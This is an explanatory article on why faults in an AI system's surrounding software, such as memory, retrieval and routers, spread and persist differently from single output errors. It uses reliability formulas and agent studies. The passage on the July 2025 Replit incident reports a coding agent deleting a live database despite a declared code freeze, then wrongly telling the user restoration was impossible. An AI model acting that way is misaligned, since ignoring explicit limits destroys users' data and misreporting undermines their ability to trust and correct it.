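# Why errors in the infrastructure around an AI model compound differently from errors in its outputs

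## What is the difference between an output error and an infrastructure error?

An AI system, such as a shop's chat assistant or a program that repairs software, consists of a model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The surrounding software controls which text goes in and what happens to the text that comes out. An output error is a mistake in one response or action of the model, such as a wrong date, a malformed command or a wrongly refused refund. An infrastructure error is a fault in one of the surrounding parts, such as an outdated document store, a bad setting or a false note in the system's memory. The fault affects every task that uses that part until someone fixes it.

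The usual reference for engineering terms is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is a cause, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is the event in which the user gets wrong service. A fault can lie dormant, and many errors never reach the user. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply these terms to AI in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They point out that an item in an AI system's memory can pass a conventional integrity check, which confirms that it is intact, and still be false, because its correctness depends on what it means and where it came from. "Infrastructure error" is a looser term that covers both a fault in a part of the system around the model and the bad state that the fault leaves there.

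### The path of one request

An agent is a language model that takes several steps with tools to complete a task. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the software that runs the model, and it consists of the model's prompts, tools, context handling and settings. Suppose a customer writes to a shop to say that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

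The message may first reach a router, which decides, unseen by the customer, which model or server handles it. Routers exist because models differ in price, speed and ability. *RouteJudge* (2026) explains that some routers try a cheap model first and call a stronger one only if the first answer looks doubtful.

Next the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it answers. Part of it is the system prompt, standing instructions that the shop's developers wrote once for all customers. Another part comes from retrieval, in which the harness searches a store of documents, here the returns policy and the product manuals, and pastes in the passages that match best. A third part is memory, text that the agent saved during earlier tasks. The documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool*, an add-on for its Claude models, gives the example of a customer-service ticket.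 The model lists its memory directory, finds one file of service guidelines and another called refund_policies.xml, and opens the guidelines before it drafts anything. The tool also adds a line to the system prompt, in capitals, instructing the model to view the directory before doing anything else. The contents of those files are likely to shape the reply.

The model then runs. It may answer at once, or it may produce a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness carries out, such as looking up the order number. The harness adds the result to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a reply.

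In the memory pattern that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lays out, the agent decides what to store after it responds. Often it also rewrites raw records of past tasks into shorter lessons, which is called consolidation. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey of such systems, describes a support agent that has handled hundreds of returns and condenses them into a rule that customers with goods damaged within seven days may have an express replacement. Du considers consolidation fragile and hard to validate, whether a developer writes the conditions for it or a language model does the summarizing.

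When a session ends, the model's context is lost unless something has saved it. Other parts of the system persist by design. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering report on a commercial agent service, describes splitting the agent into a log of everything that happened, a harness, and a sandbox where the model's code runs. If the sandbox fails, the harness can start another. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. This is sound engineering, but it also means that a false entry in the log survives every restart.

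| Part | What it does | Which tasks share it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Picks the model or server | All requests to the service | Until someone changes it |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | All tasks of that agent | Until a developer edits it |
| Document store | Supplies reference texts | Every task whose search hits the text | Until someone updates the store |
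| Memory | Supplies notes and rules from past tasks | Later tasks that read the note | Until something overwrites or deletes it |
| Model weights | Turn context into output | Every user of the model | Until the developer replaces the model |
| Context | Holds the text for the current step | One task | Until the session ends |
| Tool call | Acts on an outside system | One task | A moment, though its effect may stay |

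### Reach, duration and return

Output errors and infrastructure errors differ in reach (how many tasks they affect), duration, and return (whether their effects later become inputs to the same system). A typical output error affects one task, ends with the session, and does not return. An infrastructure error affects many tasks and lasts until somebody finds it, and its effects may or may not return.

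Du's survey writes the agent's cycle as two equations, and they show where each property comes from:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the model π chooses an action aₜ based on the new input xₜ, what the reading function R fetches from memory Mₜ, and the current goals gₜ. The update function U then builds the next version of the memory from the old one, the input, the action, the feedback oₜ from the environment and any reward signal rₜ. A mistake in aₜ that U never writes to memory occurs only once. A mistake in Mₜ reaches the model again at every later step that fetches it, which gives the mistake reach and duration. Because U also uses aₜ, an action based on a bad memory can help write the next memory (return). In Du's words, "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream."

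An error can return in later work without being copied. Du describes an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain call to an outside service always fails. The agent stops making the call, so it never collects the evidence that would overturn the belief, and the false note lasts longer without multiplying.

Many infrastructure errors have no return. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects incidents from working systems. In one, a rebuilt search index fed irrelevant documents to a model for eleven days before anyone noticed. That fault had reach and duration, and it did harm without the wrong answers coming back.

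A wrong answer does not reveal which kind of error produced it. *MemTrace* (2026) sorts the failures of memory systems by the stage at which the needed information went missing: the system never captured it, damaged it in an update, deleted it, or held it but failed to retrieve it. The last category is the response error, in which the context contained all the necessary evidence but the model still got the answer wrong. This is purely an output error. In the other categories, the model may have made no mistake. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) write in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that when retrieval is bad, the model "reasons correctly but over the wrong context."

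*StateWise* (2026) compared agents that had a correct memory record, a corrupted one or none, with everything else held fixed. A single wrong record substantially impaired task completion and induced unsafe actions. Agents sometimes repair output errors before the task ends. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents recovered from between 3.3% and 25.9% of malformed tool calls, either because they noticed that the intended change had not happened or because they checked the call against the tool's specification. That rate is modest, but the agent gets the feedback during the task, when it can still use it. A false rule in memory produces no such signal, because a call that follows the rule is well formed.

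### An invented example: the refund rule

In a hypothetical example, a shop's support agent answers 1,000 questions a day, 40 of them about refunds. The shop's policy is to return the money to the customer's card.

The agent mistakenly tells one customer that refunds come only as store credit. It starts the next refund question with a fresh context and answers correctly.

Now suppose instead that a customer once asked for store credit, the agent arranged it, and consolidation turned this single case into a saved rule: "Refunds are paid as store credit." Every refund question now brings the rule into the context, and the agent follows it. Nobody notices for 25 days. The count is

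40 refund questions a day × 25 days = 1,000 wrong answers.

More generally, the number of wrong answers is the number of tasks per day that use the faulty part, times the share of those tasks that the fault spoils, times the number of days until someone removes the fault. In the example, the share is 100%, the worst case. If retrieval had brought up the rule for only half of the refund questions, the total would have been 500. Most of the damage comes from the last factor, the detection delay, which is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery. If somebody had read the day's refund answers on the first evening, the total would have been 40.

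It is fairer to compare the infrastructure error with all the random errors a model would make over the same 25 days, since comparing it with a single wrong answer makes it look a thousand times worse. The agent answers 25,000 questions in that time, so a model that erred at random on 4% of them would also give 1,000 wrong answers. Those errors would arise separately, and correcting one would leave 999, whereas the refund errors share one cause and deleting one line stops them all. But until that line is deleted, a customer with a refund question gets the same wrong answer every time, while a customer who doubts a random error can ask again and will probably get the right answer. With the infrastructure error, the shop's overall accuracy would be 96% although its accuracy on refunds was zero.

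In the example so far, the wrong answers go out to customers but don't feed back into the agent. If the agent also turns its transcripts into rules every week, then after seven days it has 280 transcripts in which refunds came as store credit, and they look like strong evidence for the rule. If someone deletes the rule but leaves the transcripts, the agent may recreate it the following week.

### Three things that "compound" can mean

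People say of both kinds of error that they compound, and they mean at least three different things by it.

One form of compounding occurs in a chain of steps that fails if any step fails. If each step of a ten-step task succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, and no errors are repaired, the task succeeds about 60% of the time. Guo and colleagues mean this when they warn that small errors can compound over many steps. Often the steps are not independent, and an early mistake makes the later ones worse. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) observes that in database work, later stages treat earlier results as ground truth, and the system becomes "increasingly confident yet increasingly wrong." In both cases, the errors compound within a single task.

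"Compound" can also mean that harm adds up across tasks. The refund rule produces 40 wrong answers a day, so the total reaches 80 after two days and 1,000 after twenty-five. The total grows linearly because the fault itself stays the same size. Du writes that "silent failures compound" when an agent moves the wrong records out of its context, each time with a slightly worse response and no error message. "Accumulate" would have been more exact, since nothing in that description makes copies of itself.

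The remaining meaning of compounding is that an error makes copies of itself. Only this meaning resembles compound interest, where growth depends on how much is already there. Zhou and colleagues describe a loop in which a poisoned memory entry leads to a flawed skill (a saved procedure that the agent reuses), and the records of that skill in use contaminate the memory further. Such an error spreads if the system copies it faster than it removes it, and otherwise dies out. Du warns that one false lesson could influence thousands of decisions over weeks. Both mechanisms are plausible, but they are inferred from how the parts connect rather than measured.

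*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) uses the term "compound AI system" for a language model joined to retrievers, tools, memory and other components. "Compound" there means "made of several parts" and does not describe how errors behave.

### Two cases at the border

An output becomes infrastructure once something stores it where later tasks will read it. The refund rule was an output, a sentence the model wrote during consolidation, and it would have been harmless if it had appeared only in a conversation that someone then closed. A faulty file that a coding agent adds to a shared project becomes infrastructure in the same way. The category therefore depends on how the text is used now, not on who or what wrote it. Experiments in *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) support drawing the line at storage. The paper traced errors across conversation turns along two routes,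 memory updates and the questions that followed. The memory route typically contributed more, and repairing it helped more than repairing the questions alone. Repairing both nearly eliminated the remaining errors, so the questions also mattered.

The model's weights are harder to classify. Weights are the numbers a network acquires in training, and they are ordinarily understood to be the model itself, not something around it. Yet a single set of weights may serve millions of users, as Zhou and colleagues note, and it stays in service until the developer replaces it. A false fact in the weights can reach everyone who asks about it. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, counts weight-level storage as one form of memory, and Du adds that it is the hardest form to audit and to delete from.

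If infrastructure means everything around the model, a flaw in the weights is not an infrastructure error. It still has the reach and duration of one, and it can recur if the model's outputs end up in later training data. Model mistakes also cluster, so the refund example was too favorable to models in assuming a random 4%. Users who ask the same question may well get the same wrong answer even when everything around the model works correctly. How far an error spreads depends on whether the faulty thing is shared and lasting, which is usually true of the parts around a model but not of a single output.

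## How do mistakes compound within one task?

The ten-step task described earlier, with its 60% chance of success, is one case of a general formula. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and cannot repair a mistake, its chance of getting through t steps is

P(success after t steps) = pᵗ.

To find the length at which the agent has an even chance, set pᵗ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. That gives t × ln(p) = ln(0.5), and so

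t₅₀ = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

This length is the agent's 50% horizon. It is about 69 steps for p = 0.99 and about 693 for p = 0.999. When the error rate is small, the horizon is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can do tasks ten times as long. Requiring a higher chance of success shortens the horizon a great deal. At p = 0.99, it falls to 22 steps for an 80% chance of success and to one step for a 99% chance.

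Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the formula its best-known pessimistic reading in March 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed." An autoregressive model writes text one small piece at a time, basing each piece on the ones before. If every piece has a fixed chance of making the answer irreversibly wrong, the chance that the whole answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, but emphasize how much small gains in accuracy extend a model's horizon. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but its horizon grows from 69 steps to 693.

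Both readings assume that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. If the agent instead catches and fixes a share r of its mistakes before they do harm, its effective error rate is (1 − p)(1 − r). In the hardware-fault experiments described earlier, agents recovered from at most 25.9% of malformed tool calls, and that recovery rate would extend a 69-step horizon to about 93 steps. An agent that repaired 90% of its mistakes would reach 693 steps, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes.

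### Does accuracy hold steady during a task?

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy with a task that needed no outside knowledge or planning, so only its length could make it hard. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running sum and reported the new sum. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, performed best in this experiment, where it had to answer without written reasoning. Even so, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy were the same at every step, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to produce that result, but its accuracy on the first step was nearly perfect.

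Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous sum, even if that sum was already wrong. An early mistake therefore did not automatically make later turns count as wrong, but accuracy per turn still fell.

Accuracy may have fallen because the context gets longer with every turn, and models are known to do worse on long contexts, or because the context fills up with the model's own wrong answers. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up histories containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still below its starting value, so length did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as they raised the share of wrong answers. They use the term "self-conditioning" for a model becoming more likely to make mistakes when its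 context contains mistakes it appears to have made.

Errors in the history also made larger models less accurate. Three open models with more than 200 billion parameters were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, so scale had largely solved the problem of length, at least up to that point. Their accuracy still dropped as the injected error rate rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from how language models are trained. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum, a pattern that larger models are better at picking up.

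Training a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, known as thinking, did remove the effect. The thinking versions of the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Reinforcement learning may also have helped, since it rewards completing the task rather than producing a likely continuation.

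Another remedy Sinha and colleagues tried was to keep only the most recent turns in the context of Gemma3 12B, a Google model. The smaller they made this window, the longer the model stayed accurate. That works for a running sum because the model needs only the last total, but a coding agent that lost the specification after five steps would be missing information it still needed. Telling models to check their earlier totals worked less well because the checking used up the context and some models made arithmetic mistakes while doing it.

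Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words a model could sum in one response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple formula, that is about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested could not get past six steps. The scores for leading models date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of those models.

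It is less certain how much of this carries over to real work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning was present in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world). In one shopping run, the agent rephrased its search and paged through irrelevant results in an endless loop. These percentages depend on the researchers' judgment of what went wrong, and an agent can repeat itself for other reasons.

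### Different abilities fail in different ways

A reader also can't tell from a single number p which ability is failing. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small non-thinking model, Qwen3-8B, keep a ledger for 400 steps. At each step the model had to recognize whether a record had appeared before, process the current record (mostly a small addition), and write a counter one higher than the last. Serval scored each ability separately.

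The model's error rate in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. This was partly because late steps were harder, since a record from 300 steps ago can recur only after step 300. The model did not miss a larger share of duplicates from 5 or 40 steps back late in the run than early. But it also reported new records as old ones more often, 39 times in the second half compared with once in the first. Processing of the current record showed no clear decline, and the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps.

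Then Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record. The counter now failed in all 20 runs, with little visible effect on the additions. In a separate experiment without the irrelevant text, Serval added ten to one past counter value in the model's history. In all 20 runs, the model carried the extra ten forward and never corrected it.

This mechanism differs from self-conditioning. After the change, the model correctly made each new line one higher than the last. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring rule, it would have made no further mistakes, although every line it wrote was wrong. The false value behaved like a small infrastructure error that lasted for one task. The repair also resembled an infrastructure repair. When outside software stated the true count before each message, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable. With the irrelevant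 text still arriving at every step, 8 of 15 runs recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those 8 later went wrong again.

Serval tested one small model family on a trivial counter, so the exact numbers will not transfer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested thinking models and found that p also varies with the total length of the task. The task was a chain of small calculations in which each result feeds the next, and each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. Zhao ran 100 chains eight times at each length. Qwen3-8B, this time with its reasoning switched on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed. The gap appeared again in three more experiments. With a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and chains of 48 and 96 steps, it was 31.5 percentage points.

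Earlier mistakes cannot explain all of this. In one experiment, Zhao looked only at runs that had no errors through step 18. Of these, 1.8% failed within the next six steps when the task was 24 steps long, and 13.4% when it was 48 steps long. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for the largest part of the difference. So thinking may protect a model from its own earlier errors but not from the length of the task.

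Zhao also checked whether the failure rate rises during a run. If it stayed level or fell, the chance of getting 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, the 48-step success rate was 49.5 percentage points below that minimum. For these models on this task, pᵗ overestimated the success rate.

### An older result on recovery

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analyzed a related problem in programs that learn to act by copying an expert, such as a program that learns to steer a car in a racing game from recordings of a good driver. The recordings show the car in the middle of the road. If the program makes one mistake and drifts to the edge, it has no example of what to do there, because the expert never drifted that far. It may then keep making mistakes until the end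 of the run.

Suppose the imitator errs with probability ε at each step as long as it is on the expert's path, and that after its first error every remaining step goes wrong. An error at step t of a task with T steps then costs about T − t bad steps. Summing the chance of an error times its cost over all the steps gives

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

Ross and Bagnell proved that the extra penalty can grow with the square of the task's length, T, and that it never exceeds εT² if the penalty for each step is at most one. With ε = 0.001, a 100-step task has about 5 bad steps on average, and a 200-step task has about 19, nearly four times as many.

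If the imitator can get back to the expert's path within u steps, each mistake causes at most about u bad steps, and the total is at most about uεT, which grows in proportion to the task's length. If recovery takes at most ten steps, the two tasks would average no more than one and two bad steps, respectively. DAgger, the method Ross and Bagnell published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, achieves this linear growth by letting the imitator act, recording the situations it ends up in, and asking the expert what to do in each.

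The formula pᵗ gives the chance of a flawless run, while Ross and Bagnell's bound is on the amount of bad behavior in an average run. An agent that often errs but quickly recovers does very poorly on the first measure and quite well on the second, which is closer to what the user cares about in most practical work. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts has some of the same benefit as DAgger, because the model practices in the situations that its own mistakes create.

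### How long are the tasks that agents now complete?

The tasks that AI agents can complete have been getting longer, which we would not expect if uncorrected errors doomed long tasks. The evaluation group METR tracks this with a time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an agent is expected to complete half the time. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which are the two quantities, p and r, that lengthen the horizon in the formula above.

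METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the time a task would take a human. Its horizon is then a half-life, which can be used to calculate its success rate on tasks of other lengths. This is pᵗ with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a one-hour half-life would finish an eight-hour task 0.4% of the time, and one with a 27-hour half-life would finish it 81% of the time. The exponential decay that worried LeCun remains, but its rate has dropped enough for an agent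 to finish most tasks that take a human a working day. High reliability is still much harder to achieve, since the same model gives the 27-hour agent a 99% chance of success only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

These conversions are rough, because the half-life model is probably wrong in detail. It predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, would have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord later dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a more flexible curve fitted the data with a failure rate that falls over time. This would suggest that agents which survive the start of a task become less likely to fail as they continue.

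Zhao shows why the conclusion does not follow. If half of all tasks have a 10% chance of failure per step and the other half 1%, the failure rate across the whole set is 5.5% at the first step. After twenty steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so the rate among the surviving runs is about 2.2%, even though the rate on each task has not changed. METR's own data contain such a mixture. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizon curves are therefore compatible with failure rates that fall, stay level or rise within each task. Zhao's controlled chains are better evidence on that point, though they come from small models and an artificial task.

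The growth in horizons is better supported. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained, well specified and automatically scored. An agent can recover from a mistake more easily when a failing test reveals it.

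### Where the damage stops, and one case where it didn't

The mechanisms described so far can make an error compound faster than pᵗ predicts within a task, but they all work through the context and stop when the session ends, so the error spoils only one task.

This holds only if nothing has left the context. An agent may save a false lesson to its memory or pass a wrong result to another agent. It may also take an action in the outside world that can't be undone, and a single step is enough to do that.

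In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent nevertheless ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then made a second output error by telling Lemkin that the data could not be restored. When he tried the restore function, it worked.

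A single mistaken command was enough to delete the database here. An agent with a one-in-100,000 chance of issuing such a command per task would do very well on any benchmark, but a service that ran 1,000 tasks a day would still lose a database about every hundred days. In the formula for the horizon, a deleted database and a misspelled file name each count as one failed step.

The infrastructure also contributed to the accident. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in the context, and a model can fail to follow an instruction. Nothing outside the model stopped the command, because the agent had direct access to the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The lack of such a barrier is itself an infrastructure error. It does no harm on most days, but it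 exposes every customer whose agent makes the same mistake. Lemkin recovered the data from a working backup, which was also part of the infrastructure.

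## When does a shared fault add up, and when does it grow?

A shared fault makes tasks fail together, its harm adds up over time, and the fault grows if the system copies it. Simple models of each effect help interpret the experiments on groups of agents, whose results at first seem to contradict one another.

### Tasks that fail together

Suppose a service handles n = 10,000 requests a day, and each has a probability p = 1% of getting a wrong answer. On average, np = 100 answers a day will be wrong whatever the cause, but the cause affects how much that number varies from day to day.

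The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts plus the covariances of all the pairs. Each request contributes p(1 − p). Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes r × p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between the errors on two requests: 0 if they are independent, 1 if they always occur together. This gives

variance of the error count = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r].

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures the typical distance from the average. With independent errors it is about 10, so the service gives between 70 and 130 wrong answers on nearly every day. With r = 0.01 it is about 100. If all the requests share a single cause, it is 995. The service then gives no wrong answers on 99 days out of 100 and 10,000 on the other day.

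A correlation of 0.01 between errors is too small to notice by looking at two requests. Over 10,000 requests, it makes the daily error count ten times as variable as it would be if errors were independent, because those requests form about 50 million pairs.

Correlation also weakens testing. When estimating an error rate, n requests whose errors have correlation r provide only as much information as n / [1 + (n − 1)r] independent requests. At r = 0.01, a test with 10,000 requests is about as informative as one with 99 independent requests. If one shared cause makes all the requests fail or succeed together, the test is equivalent to a single trial, and a team that runs it when the fault is absent will measure an error rate of zero.

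Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure for several failures that share one cause and therefore happen together. It matters to them because it defeats backups. Suppose three copies of a system answer every question and the majority wins. If each copy errs independently 1% of the time, at least two of them err together with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.03%.

If three copies of a model each err 1% of the time because they all read the same outdated document, they give the same wrong answers, and a majority vote among them also fails 1% of the time. Even a small shared cause makes the vote much less reliable. If a tenth of each copy's 1% error rate comes from a shared cause and the rest is independent, the vote fails about 0.12% of the time, roughly four times as often as with fully independent errors.

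### Do models share their mistakes too?

An obvious objection is that the model's weights are shared too, so its own mistakes can recur with no fault in anything around it.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on multiple-choice tests. On one test, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree on a third of the questions that both got wrong. The models agreed substantially more often than that, and two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of such questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an agreement rate of about 60% from the same study, for a leaderboard of more than 350 models. Models from the same company agreed more often.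 So did more accurate models, which means that using better models may make their votes less independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When several models failed a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, although the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Comparing a vote with its best member is a little unfair, but 15 independent voters who were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95%.

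These studies look at several models answering one question. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) instead tests whether one model's errors on different questions occur together. Small open models each made between 30 and 100 passes through the same set of questions, and Ali checked whether groups of questions were answered correctly on the same passes and incorrectly on the same passes. A model's knowledge does not change between passes, so only something the questions share within a pass can produce such a pattern.

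Ali found no such groups in the 12 runs where every answer had its own random seed (the number that starts the random choices a model makes while writing). The groups appeared in all three runs where the questions in a pass shared infrastructure, namely a seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt.

The result comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the test would usually miss a small cluster of related questions. Ali kept only questions that a model got right on between 5% and 95% of passes, so the test excludes firm misconceptions, which produce the same wrong answer every time.

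So the objection is right about questions that touch the same gap in a model's knowledge, because the model is a common cause of those errors. Infrastructure can also link errors on unrelated questions. The remedies also differ. A second model from another company may catch some of the first one's misconceptions, but if both models read the same outdated document, the second is likely to repeat the same error.

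### Harm that adds up

Correlation describes how errors cluster, but the total harm from a fault that stays constant is error rate × traffic × detection delay, as in the refund example. If a wrong setting in a router sends 2% of 50,000 daily requests to a server that garbles them, the service gives 1,000 wrong answers a day and 30,000 in a month. The total grows linearly because Monday's wrong answers don't affect Tuesday's.

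People discover many faults through the wrong answers they cause, so the detection delay often depends on how fast the harm accumulates. If each wrong answer has a fixed chance q of leading someone to the fault, someone will find it after an average of 1/q wrong answers. With q = 0.1%, the average is 1,000. The faulty router would reach that number in one day, while a fault that spoils ten answers a day would take 100 days. Under this assumption, a small fault does as much total harm as a large one, but over a longer time.

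Complaints about an unchanging fault can also accelerate if traffic is growing or more tasks begin to use the faulty part. A chart of those complaints may look as if the fault is spreading, but there is only one fault, and removing it ends the harm.

### Harm that grows

Now suppose the fault can make copies. Let x(t) be the number of false notes in an agent's memory on day t. Ordinary mistakes add s new ones a day, cleaning removes a share d of the existing ones, and each existing note leads the agent to write b further false notes a day on average. Then

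x(t + 1) = (1 − d + b)x(t) + s.

If copying is slower than removal (b < d), the number of false notes settles at s/(d − b), and if copying is faster, it keeps growing. The table starts with a clean memory and uses s = 1 and d = 0.2, so each day one new false note appears and cleaning removes a fifth of the old ones.

| Copies per note per day (b) | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
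| 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Settles at 5 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 10 | 10 | Settles at 10 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 30 | 60 | Rises by 1 a day |
| 0.25 | 13 | 66 | 354 | Doubles about every 14 days in the long run |
| 0.3 | 16 | 164 | 3,035 | Doubles about every 7 days in the long run |

False notes multiply when b is greater than d. A false note survives for 1/d days on average, so it makes an average of b/d copies before it disappears. Epidemiologists call the corresponding number for a disease its reproduction number. At b = 0.1 it is 0.5, so each note makes too few copies to replace itself. At b = 0.25 it is 1.25, so each note more than replaces itself.

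Someone monitoring such a system could hardly tell the two memories apart from a single early count. In the table, the memory that will settle holds 7 false notes on day 10, and the one that will reach 354 holds 13.

Near the threshold, small changes in the rates matter more than large cleanups. With b = 0.25, raising the daily removal from 20% to 30% makes the number of notes settle at 20. If the operator instead leaves the rates alone and deletes nine-tenths of the notes on day 60, the number returns to 354 about 39 days later.

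The rates here are invented, and the model holds them constant and sets no limit on the number of notes. In a real memory, growth slows once most of the notes on a subject are false. Experiments on stored mistakes are needed to determine whether real agents' memories lie above the threshold. Most research on copying so far has studied groups of agents, where an error spreads whenever one agent's output enters another's context.

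### A growth threshold for networks of agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, built a version of this model for networks. It follows a single false claim through a group of agents. The quantity sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. An agent that relies on it drops it with probability δ per round, and passes it to each agent that reads its output with probability β. Setting aᵢⱼ = 1 if agent i reads agent j, and 0 otherwise, gives

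sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))].

The first term covers agents that keep the claim. In the second term, the product is the chance that none of the agents that *i* reads passes the claim on, so the square bracket is the chance that at least one does.

While few agents hold the claim, the equation is close to a linear one:

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s(t).

Here A is the table of who reads whom, and I leaves each agent's own value in place. This has the same form as the equation for false notes, with δ as the removal rate and no new errors. The copying rate is β times ρ(A), the spectral radius of A. The spectral radius is the factor by which the network would multiply a claim per round in the long run if passing it on always succeeded and nobody already held it. For five agents that all read one another it is 4, and for a hub with four workers it is 2. The claim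 should spread at first if

βρ(A) > δ.

To fit β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran each layout 20 times, with five agents and five rounds per run. The spectral radii in the table follow from the layouts.

| Layout | β | δ | ρ(A) | Agents reached at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (hub and four workers) | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.02 | At most 1.73 | 82% |
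| Mesh (all read all) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The chain contradicts the criterion. Its spectral radius is zero, so βρ(A) is also zero. That is below the threshold of 0.005, so the claim should have faded, but it reached 92% of the agents.

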